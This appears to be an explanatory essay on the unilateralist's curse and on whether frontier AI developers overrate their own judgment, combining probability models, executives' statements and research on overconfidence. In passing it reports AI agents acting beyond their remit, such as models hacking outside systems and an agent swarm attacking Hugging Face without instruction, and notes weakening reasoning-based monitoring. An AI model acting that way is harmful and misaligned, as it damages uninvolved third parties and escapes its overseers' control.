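# Why each AI developer may believe it is the best-informed actor

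## The decision that several AI developers face separately

A frontier developer is an organisation able to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the most capable level. Only a handful exist. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page safety pact at the White House in September 2026. These six companies make up most of the American side of the industry, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Frontier developers repeatedly have to judge whether a more powerful system is safe enough to build, train or release. A developer that can make this choice without the others' consent faces a go-ahead decision. Each developer may also believe that it understands the danger better than its rivals do and is therefore best placed to decide, although at most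 one of them can be the best informed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made such a decision in the autumn of 2026 and chose caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the delay. Anthropic could have waited or started on time without any rival's permission, and its delay did not bind other developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,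 2026) reproduces a passage of the announcement in which Amodei put the leading American companies within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

An American developer's decision to release a model is not entirely its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a US Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model, and says this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But by the time of release, the company has already decided to train the system. Developers also lack a shared standard for how much danger is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems how to get developers to apply their criteria for accepting risk more consistently.

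A misjudgment here can hurt people who had no part in it, whereas a carmaker that overestimates demand for a new model loses its shareholders' money. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the examples of a cyberattack and a biological weapon, and says that whether an AI system can help with either depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how it tests them. The victims of such an attack may never have used the product. Some harm to outsiders has already occurred. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also mentions that Anthropic's own share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The benefits spread widely too, in medicine for instance, which is why the decision is hard and why sensible people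 can disagree about it.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) worked out what happens when several actors face such a decision separately. They were writing about these decisions in general rather than AI companies in particular, and their examples include a scientist who reveals a dangerous virus and a country that cools the planet on its own initiative. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to strip large areas of farmland.

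Suppose that N actors could each launch the same project. The project has a true value V to the world, counting all benefits and harms, and V is the same whoever launches it. Nobody knows V, but each actor has a signal, a piece of evidence from which it estimates the value as V + d. Here d is a random error that averages zero and is independent of the other actors' errors. Each actor launches the project if its estimate is above zero, and a single launch is enough for the project to happen.

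Now let the project be harmful, with V = −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that the harm is about as big as a typical error. One actor on its own goes wrong only if its error exceeds +1, which has a probability of 0.159. With four actors, the world escapes only if all four avoid that mistake. The probability of this is 0.841 multiplied by itself four times, or 0.501, which leaves a probability of 0.499 that at least one of them goes ahead. With five actors it is 0.578. In general the probability of a wrongful launch is

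P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. As N grows, P climbs towards 1; for ten actors it is already 0.82.

The actors' judgment is no worse in the last case than in the first, but whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates tends to be above the truth. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overrated the goods, and so pays too much. Bostrom and colleagues call their version the unilateralist's curse. It works in only one direction. If the project were good (V = +1), one or two overcautious actors would do no damage, because somebody else would almost certainly go ahead.

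Replacing greedy or overoptimistic executives with conscientious ones would not change the 0.578, because all the actors in the model already want what is best for everyone and are as likely to underrate the project as to overrate it. Real companies have the further problems that they need revenue and may lean towards optimism about their own products. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, says in a note that if estimates run too high on average, even a single actor may well launch something harmful, and treats this as unrelated to the curse.

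Assuming that the actors' errors are independent overstates the probability for AI developers. They read much the same research and hire one another's staff, so some of their errors must be shared. If all five made exactly the same error, the probability would fall to 0.159, the same as for a single actor. For any real group, it presumably lies between that and the figure for independent errors. It also matters whether a launch can be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published.

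### Raising the bar, or letting one actor decide

An actor that understands the curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others decline. In that case they presumably saw less promising evidence, which is a reason to think its own estimate is too high. It should therefore estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else has declined. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction when they bid below their own estimate of what an item is worth.

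In practice this means requiring more than a barely positive estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more for a case in which the projects' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the errors in the actors' estimates also have a variance of 1, and all the actors know this and follow the same rule. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate exceeds 0. With two actors the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1, which is one standard deviation of the projects' true values.

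Their other remedy sounds like a joke. The tallest actor decides on its own estimate, and the rest stay out of it. Height has no bearing on judgment, so the rule picks one decision-maker without regard to who happens to be most optimistic, and the number of actors stops mattering. The model's arithmetic for four actors comes out as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good project (V = +1) goes ahead |
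|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | 0.499 | 0.999 |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 0.088 | 0.938 |
| The tallest decides | 0.159 | 0.841 |

Both remedies block some good projects but reduce harmful launches by far more. "The Unilateralist's Curse" treats the height rule as unlikely to be adopted, and the rule gives no protection if the tallest actor judges badly. The paper favors existing laws where these help, or a majority vote among those able to act. With five actors and V = −1, the probability that a majority would wrongly approve the project is only 0.031. Few laws apply across borders, which matters for AI. If every country defers to its own rules, the most permissive country decides, and the curse recurs among countries. Whether actors should defer to the group at all is disputed, because much progress began with people who refused to.

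*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the standard result of the curse depends on actors who naively follow their own impression. In a simpler version, a project is either good or bad, with even odds, and everyone's impression is equally reliable. An actor with a favourable impression reasons that its choice matters only if all the others have declined, concludes that they must have seen bad signs, and declines as well. But the others can reason in the same way. If everybody declines whatever they have seen, their declining reveals nothing, so the actor has reason to trust its own impression again. Actors can resolve this circularity by going ahead only some of the time when their impression is favourable. That keeps harmful launches from becoming inevitable as the group grows, though a majority vote still does much better.

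People seem to manage only part of this. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, some of them AI researchers, judges, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants went ahead too often overall, and often did so when their own information made the project look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reluctance reduced the excess when only a few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier developers are few and the stakes are high, so the same reluctance may restrain them. However, the participants were individuals making a choice in a study, whereas a company can spread responsibility over a board, a safety team and several layers of management until no one person feels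 much of it.

### When one actor judges better than the rest

So far everyone's errors have been the same size, but they can differ. The usual measure of this difference is precision, which is one divided by the variance of a judgment's random error, so less error means higher precision. An actor whose error has a standard deviation of 1 has a precision of 1. If another actor's standard deviation is a third as large, its variance is one ninth and its precision is 9.

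Suppose that second actor is one of five developers, the other four have a precision of 1, and the project is again harmful, with V = −1. The accurate developer would wrongly go ahead with a probability of 0.001. Yet if all five act separately, the probability that at least one launches the project is still 0.50, because the accurate developer's restraint doesn't stop the other four. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups campaigning on behalf of possibly conscious AI systems, makes the general point that where reliability varies, the more error-prone actors take harmful unilateral steps more often. In the example, when exactly one developer launches the harmful project, it is one of the four weaker judges in more than 99 cases out of 100.

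Suppose instead that everyone knows which developer is accurate and leaves the decision to it. The probability of a wrongful launch drops from 0.50 to 0.001. With a majority vote of the five, the probability would be 0.014, roughly ten times as high, because the vote counts the best judgment no more heavily than the others. Letting one actor decide is clearly sensible here. That developer would do better still if it first heard the other four and weighted each opinion in proportion to its precision, since even weak evidence helps when the errors are independent.

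The best judge among the developers has a good claim to decide alone only if its advantage is large. If its typical error were half the size of the others' (a precision of 4), it would go wrong on its own with a probability of 0.023, compared with 0.017 for a majority vote.

Developers cannot directly observe which of them is the most precise. Each has to infer its own precision from its track record, staff and access to evidence, and it sees much less of what its rivals have. Suppose five developers all have a precision of 1, but each sincerely believes that it is the one with a precision of 9. Even if all five accept that the most accurate developer should decide, each decides for itself, and the probability of a wrongful launch returns to 0.578. That figure does not include any effect of misplaced confidence on how each developer reads its evidence.

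## What developers have claimed about their own judgment

The founders and executives of AI companies say that powerful AI would be safer in their hands than in someone else's, though the companies do not publish estimates of how precise their judgment is. The claim to be safer can mean four things. A developer may have more evidence about the danger than its rivals, for instance from experiments on an unreleased model. It may interpret evidence more accurately, and so draw better conclusions than a rival from the same test results. It may have better motives, wanting what is good for the world while a rival wants money or power. Or it may take more care, by testing for longer and holding a system back when in doubt.

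A developer claims to be best informed only when it claims to have better evidence or to read the evidence more accurately. Either advantage makes its estimate more precise. The developer's motives determine what it wants to do with the estimate, and its care determines how high the estimate must be before it goes ahead.

A very careful developer can still do a lot of damage if it forecasts badly. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, suppose a careful developer goes ahead only if it estimates a project's value at more than 1, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2. A less careful rival goes ahead on any estimate above 0, but its errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5.

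| Developer | Chance of launching a harmful project (V = −1) | Chance of launching a good project (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor forecasts, careful (bar at 1) | 0.159 | 0.500 |
| Good forecasts, less careful (bar at 0) | 0.023 | 0.977 |
| Poor forecasts, extremely careful (bar at 3) | 0.023 | 0.159 |

The careful developer launches the harmful project seven times as often as its rival and also turns down half of the good ones. If it raises its bar to 3, it does no more harm than the rival but turns down 84% of the good projects. This extra caution can offset the harm from poor forecasts only if the developer knows how poor they are, since a developer that believed its forecasts were accurate would see no reason to set the bar at 3.

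Having more evidence doesn't guarantee that a developer will interpret it more accurately, either. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems drive their own improvement. He bases this on results that only OpenAI has seen. But he also writes that the company's large training runs are experiments whose outcomes sometimes surprise it, and that the results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

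Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. She wrote that the speed of progress surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions. A good forecaster should be surprised about equally often in both directions. Someone who keeps being surprised in the same direction is updating too little, even with an insider's view.

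### OpenAI's founders on Google and on one another

OpenAI began with a judgment about a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces this email and others that came out through Musk's later lawsuit. Altman did not say why he wanted someone other than Google, but he was probably thinking of motives, because he suggested a nonprofit structure through which the technology would belong to the world.

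A month later Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", which is a claim about how careful the project would be. He wanted five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He wrote that "the 5 of us would decide" how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. None of the five was an AI researcher, and Altman gave no reason to expect them to judge well. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. By November the plan included a bylaw requiring the consent of the project's own board before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

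On the day OpenAI launched, Musk wrote to the team that its rivals outgunned it by a ridiculous margin, but that OpenAI had right on its side. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that a victory for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". If OpenAI was as outgunned as Musk said, Google probably had more evidence about AI, since that evidence comes largely from experiments, which need people and computers. Musk was in effect arguing for OpenAI on the grounds that the better-informed company had worse intentions.

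Brockman came closest to claiming superior understanding outright. In January 2018 Musk, the main funder, wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure. Brockman replied with a plan in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its response to Musk's lawsuit. He believed that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety", at least in broad strokes, within three years. He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. Nobody had solved safety by early 2021, when the three years ended.

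Other forecasts from those years had mixed success. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, predicted that by the end of August his team would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system. He also thought that robotics should be completely solved within three years. Neither prediction came true, but in the same email he correctly argued that progress would depend on far more computing power. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Three months later OpenAI announced a new structure for raising capital, so his forecast is hard to score.

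A letter from September 2017 suggests why the founders talked so much about motives. Sutskever and Brockman praised Altman's record of accurate judgment, telling him that whenever they were stuck, he had found an answer that turned out to be "deep and correct". But they had not been able to trust his judgments fully during the negotiations over OpenAI's structure, because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. They told Musk that they feared he would keep absolute control of the technology. If people doubt an expert's motives, they can't make much use of even accurate judgment, because they don't know whether he is reporting it honestly. The same difficulty would arise if several companies tried to leave a decision to the best-informed one.

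### Altman and Musk in court

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central fight as whether either man would put AI safety ahead of money and control. Most of the reported testimony dealt with this question of motives.

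Musk testified that OpenAI essentially came about because of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), Musk said that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with no counterbalance. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk really cared about winning the race with Google. Both accounts concern Musk's motives, and neither gives a reason to think he understood the danger better than Page did.

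Altman told the court that Musk trusted only himself on certain decisions, where the right answer was not obvious to others but Musk believed his choice would "turn out to be correct" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). If this account is fair, Musk claimed to read evidence better than other people on the very decisions where nobody else could check him in advance. But Musk was suing to have Altman removed from his job, so Altman had reason to make him look arrogant.

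Altman also testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI better than humans at most things, "no matter how good their intents are". In an April 2026 blog post that The Decoder quotes, he compared AGI to a ring of power and said the only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he extends the worry to control by a handful of companies.

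A company can reject control by one person and still decide on its own whether to go ahead. Fortune (2026) quotes a September post in which OpenAI wrote that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The company wanted to reassure readers that humans rather than AI agents were in charge, but those humans work for OpenAI.

### Anthropic's bet and its promise to stop

Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and its case for existing resembles Altman's from 2015. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have and explains why a company that fears AI builds it. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

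A focus on safety is a matter of motives and care, so a company can be intensely focused on it and still misjudge what is safe. Anthropic claims good judgment when it calls its bet "calculated". Whether the bet is a good one depends on how soon powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic, and on whether Anthropic's presence makes its rivals safer or merely faster. A calculated bet requires someone at Anthropic to have estimated these things well, but the passage gives no odds. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of their thinking will later look misguided, and perhaps "deeply wrong". They also call commercial success central to the mission, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company is pursuing safety or sales at any given time.

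Anthropic's chief executive makes the same kind of claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the company had tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit. The essay also seems to show that a company can take care and still fail to foresee problems. During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Presumably Anthropic had not foreseen its own incidents, or it would have prevented them. They don't show that Anthropic forecasts worse than its rivals.

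In his November essay, Amodei went further and wrote that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy. His evidence is that the company has often given up revenue, or part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Such sacrifices are decent evidence of good motives, but judging the company's accuracy would require a list of its predictions and how they turned out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts part of the evidence on motives, and thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Amodei's whole strategy depends on that assertion, so it is probably the best measure of how much he trusts his own judgment.

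In the November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and promises in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise takes effect only if Anthropic's own beliefs change. An overconfident company would be slow to change them, so the promise offers the least protection when Anthropic is most wrong. The condition is also lenient, because Anthropic could go on believing that safe AI is possible in general while badly misjudging its next model. Anthropic has held back for lesser reasons, as its six-week training delay showed, but it has not promised to do so.

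Amodei does not say what would change his mind. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post, had proposed that companies state their reasons for building such dangerous systems and name the specific, verifiable observations that would make them strongly consider stopping. Outsiders could then check whether those observations had occurred. Pachocki's equivalent statement for OpenAI also gives no such criteria. He writes that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and OpenAI presumably decides what is needed. Still, both statements are public, and employees or journalists can quote them back at the companies later.

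### Meta and the other developers

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then Facebook), disagreed with the founders who warned of danger from AI. A journalist's query from April 2016 in *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes him calling Musk's fears "hysterical". He thought a huge danger from AI was far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. Zuckerberg was claiming to read the evidence better than Musk did, and this is one of the few direct claims about accuracy on record. But it is ten years old and a poor guide to what Meta believes today.

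The emails and testimony show what OpenAI's founders thought of Google DeepMind, but not how DeepMind sees itself. Musk's statements about OpenAI likewise do not show how his later company, xAI, rates its own judgment. The comparison also leaves out the Chinese developers and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. These developers' own statements have yet to be examined, so the comparison is not evidence that they claim less for themselves than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

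### Doubts from inside the companies

In September 2026, several senior employees of AI developers said openly that their companies did not know enough. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Monitoring means checking what a model is doing and why. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the model's written reasoning to do this, but Pachocki reported that the company is becoming less able to rely on that method.

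Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

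Coxon denied that the companies take enough care. Hubinger accepted that Anthropic takes care but denied that it knows enough. His estimate is in some tension with Amodei's view that the risks can become very small, although Amodei was describing what the right choices could achieve and Hubinger what he expects to happen. Two well-placed people at one company, with much the same evidence, can evidently differ considerably in how alarmed they are, so "Anthropic's judgment" means whatever the company does after they have disagreed.

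Despite all this, a company could still believe it is the best informed. An executive can accept that nobody has solved alignment and still think their own company is closest to solving it. The employees' doubts are about how much the companies know in absolute terms, and are little evidence of how each company ranks itself.

### How far to believe the statements

Companies sometimes make public statements to help them hire, and not only to report what they believe. In December 2015, when Musk and Altman were drafting the announcement that OpenAI would work for humanity as a whole, Musk wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." A few weeks later, Sutskever told the other founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. Amodei writes that many of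 Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

What developers say in public also reaches investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf can accept that the concern is genuine and still object to letting the industry police itself. Companies may also privately fund efforts that contradict their public statements. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of a long history of this and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Even detailed reports are selective. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*,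 quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The private emails are better evidence, because the people writing them did not expect strangers to read them. But they were also trying to persuade one another. Altman wanted Musk to join, and Brockman wrote his line about solving safety to a funder who was threatening to withdraw. OpenAI later selected some of the emails for publication to win an argument with Musk. The most believable statements are those that go against the speaker's interests, such as Pachocki's admission that training runs surprise OpenAI, although a warning about a company's alarming progress can also advertise the company.

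On this record, developers often claim good motives and care, but they seldom say outright that they judge the danger more accurately than their rivals. Brockman said so in 2018, Zuckerberg said so when he dismissed Musk's fears, and Altman says that Musk did too. Others only implied it, by founding a new company because they thought the matter too important to leave to the existing ones. Releasing a system doesn't show that a company holds this belief either, since it may act on its own estimate without thinking that estimate better than anyone else's. Stronger evidence would be a company releasing a system when it knew that several rivals had held back a similar one as too dangerous. That company would have to think that its rivals had misjudged the danger, or want the revenue badly enough not to mind the danger.

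## The kinds of overconfidence and how strong the evidence is

A developer that thinks it judges the danger of AI better than its rivals may be right. If it is wrong, most people would call it overconfident, a word psychologists have used for three different mistakes. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance is better than it is. Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher among others than one does. Overprecision is being surer that one's estimate is right than its accuracy warrants. Moore and Healy distinguished these mistakes in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) and showed that a person can make one while avoiding the others, or even while erring in the opposite direction on another.

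For example, a forecaster and her eight colleagues might each answer 100 yes-or-no questions every quarter, with most of them, including her, usually getting about 60 right. Before the results arrive, she guesses her own score and her colleagues' average, and gives a range that she is 90% sure contains her score. If she guesses 70 for both, with a range of 55 to 85, she overestimates her score, but she correctly places herself level with the others and her range includes her likely score. If she guesses 60 for herself and 50 for her colleagues, with a range of 50 to 70, she is right about her own score and how uncertain it is, but she overplaces herself. If she guesses 60 for both, with a range of 58 to 62, her guess and her ranking are right on average, but she is overprecise because her score often falls outside that range.

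A developer that wrongly believes it is the best informed is overplacing itself, which means ranking itself too high relative to others. Research on overplacement is the obvious place to start.

### Most people rate themselves above average

At most half of a group can be above its median, so if nine out of ten members say they are, many of them must be wrong. The finding that most people rate themselves above their group's average is called the better-than-average effect. In the best-known example, from 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked 81 American and 80 Swedish participants to compare either their driving skill or their driving safety with that of the others in the study. Among the Americans, 93% of those asked about skill and 88% of those asked about safety rated themselves above average. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%.

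*We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated Svenson's study with 1,203 American drivers. On a reconstruction of his scale, 91% claimed above-average skill. The share fell to 78% when the researchers added "average" as a possible answer, so the wording explains some of the effect but not most of it.

The effect goes well beyond driving. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 124 articles, covering 291 separate samples and more than 950,000 participants. The effect size was 0.78, meaning that the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of a typical peer was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rated themselves above the typical peer. The effect was smaller for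 abilities than for personality traits such as being considerate, so it may also be smaller for judging danger, which is an ability.

People's ratings of their own ability are also only loosely related to their actual ability. Zell and colleagues cite an earlier synthesis of 22 meta-analyses that put the average correlation between self-rated and measured ability at 0.29. If both measures follow a bell curve, this means that of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the abler about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People could rank themselves badly without overrating themselves on average, so a weak correlation is not itself a bias. But it suggests that several developers could not find the best judge among them by asking each how good it is.

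These findings show that many people must be wrong about their rank, though each may have reasoned soundly from limited evidence. Findings about one activity also do not transfer easily to another. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, warns against using drivers' high opinion of themselves to explain why an executive pursued a disastrous merger.

### On hard tasks the effect reverses

In 1999 the psychologist Justin Kruger asked 37 Cornell students to rank themselves against their classmates on four easy activities, such as driving, and four difficult ones. On most of the difficult ones, they placed themselves below average. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, asked 240 online workers about the same eight activities. In the table, 50 is average and a higher number is a better rank.

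| Activity | Average self-placement, Kruger's students | Average self-placement, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

Korbmacher and colleagues also gave other participants easier or harder versions of each activity. People who imagined driving an automatic car at home placed themselves at 66. Those who imagined driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road, placed themselves at 41, even though other people would find that harder too. But people who imagined saving 20% of their income still placed themselves at 63. Some of the analyses also failed to support the reversal. In one, difficulty no longer predicted how people ranked themselves once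 the researchers took account of how skilled they felt. Perhaps people rank themselves lower because they feel unskilled, and difficulty matters mainly because it makes them feel that way.

Moore and Healy explain the reversal with a model in which nobody wants to feel superior. A person's quiz score is X = S + L, where S is the average score of everyone who takes the quiz and L is how far she differs from it through skill or luck. Before the quiz she expects everyone, herself included, to score m. She is unsure about S, with a variance of vS, and about L, with a variance of vL. After the quiz she has an impression y of how she did, which contains an error with a variance of vE. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives

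own expected score = m + (y − m) × (vS + vL) / (vS + vL + vE)

others' expected score = m + (y − m) × vS / (vS + vL + vE)

Both estimates lie between what she expected and what she has experienced. Her estimate for others stays closer to m, because her impression tells her something about how hard the quiz was but nothing about other people's skill or luck. (The article prints a different weight in the first formula, apparently by mistake, since it would leave her relying partly on her old expectation even if she knew her score exactly.)

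Suppose m is 5 out of 10, vS is 4, and the other two variances are 2 each. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, her impression will also be 1 on average. She then expects 5 − 4 × 6/8 = 2 for herself and 5 − 4 × 4/8 = 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score but wrongly thinks she did worse than everyone else. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, she expects 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself.

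To test this, Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes and guess both their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They paid the students for scoring well and for guessing accurately.

| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Overestimation of own score | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement against the other participant | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

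The overplacement figures are adjusted for any real difference between the two people. Before seeing a quiz, the students predicted the same score, 5.36 points, for themselves and the other participant, so they did not start out expecting to do better.

The reversal does not always appear. In a 2005 experiment, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had participants vote on whether a bonus should go to the better half of the group in a vocabulary test or depend on the roll of a die. When the test was hard and real money was at stake, only 39% voted for the test. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) reports a similar online experiment with word analogies, in which 72% to 74% voted for the test. Protte's participants got 12.8 of 20 questions right, compared with about 7 in the original hard test, so the task may have been too easy to produce the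 reversal. But they described it as difficult, which suggests that people can call a task hard and still expect to beat others at it. The votes are also an imperfect measure of overplacement, because 41% of those who expected to do no better than the group still chose the test, and some test voters said they preferred having control over the outcome.

### Whether AI developers should be expected to overplace themselves

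Judging whether a new AI system could cause a catastrophe is very hard, and staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that they do not understand their systems well enough. Taken at face value, the research on hard tasks therefore predicts that each developer would notice how little it understands and suppose that its rivals are coping better. Collins describes market-entry experiments with a similar result, in which too few people entered when success looked difficult. So although the better-than-average effect has been found in hundreds of samples, it does not by itself predict that AI developers overplace themselves.

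It doesn't follow that developers underplace themselves either. In Moore and Healy's model, a hard task lowers people's view of their rank only because they think they did badly. Students facing an impossible quiz question know that they can't answer it. But a developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe may take this as a high score, although the models may have been too weak to cause one. It would then overplace itself, as people do after an easy quiz. It may also take its visible success at building capable models as a sign that it judges their dangers well. Studies of students and drivers can't settle which of these impressions dominates inside a company.

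### Overprecision in students, experts and forecasters

Overprecision did not reverse in Moore and Healy's experiment. Students were too sure on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and about other people's scores as well as their own. They gave a probability for every possible score, and the researchers used these to work out the ranges that came closest to 90% confidence. On average, the students' probabilities for the scores in a range added up to 90.5%, but the ranges contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. The students did worst before taking a quiz, when they knew least about it and only 55.1% of the ranges contained the true score. After the quiz, 85.6% did. A developer deciding whether to train a new system resembles a student before the quiz, because the system does not exist yet.

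Earlier studies had found the same thing with general-knowledge questions. Moore and Healy cite several in which people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer, but fewer than half of the ranges did. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) describes an experiment in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges with an even chance of containing the answer, and twice as many answers fell outside the ranges as inside. Telling people to widen their ranges may not help, because someone who knows about the problem may have widened them already.

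Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made by professionals since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident and were right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time. For *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt collected predictions of the results of 100 social science projects. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and those more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate. Moore and Healy's students judged their own accuracy better, since those with the worst estimates also gave the widest ranges.

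People are not always overconfident. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* summarises research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. The forecasters' errors were two to four times as large as they had allowed for when they looked two to four quarters ahead, but smaller than they had allowed for when they looked less than three months ahead. If AI developers are similar, a company could be too unsure about next month's test results and far too sure about how its model will affect the world a year from now.

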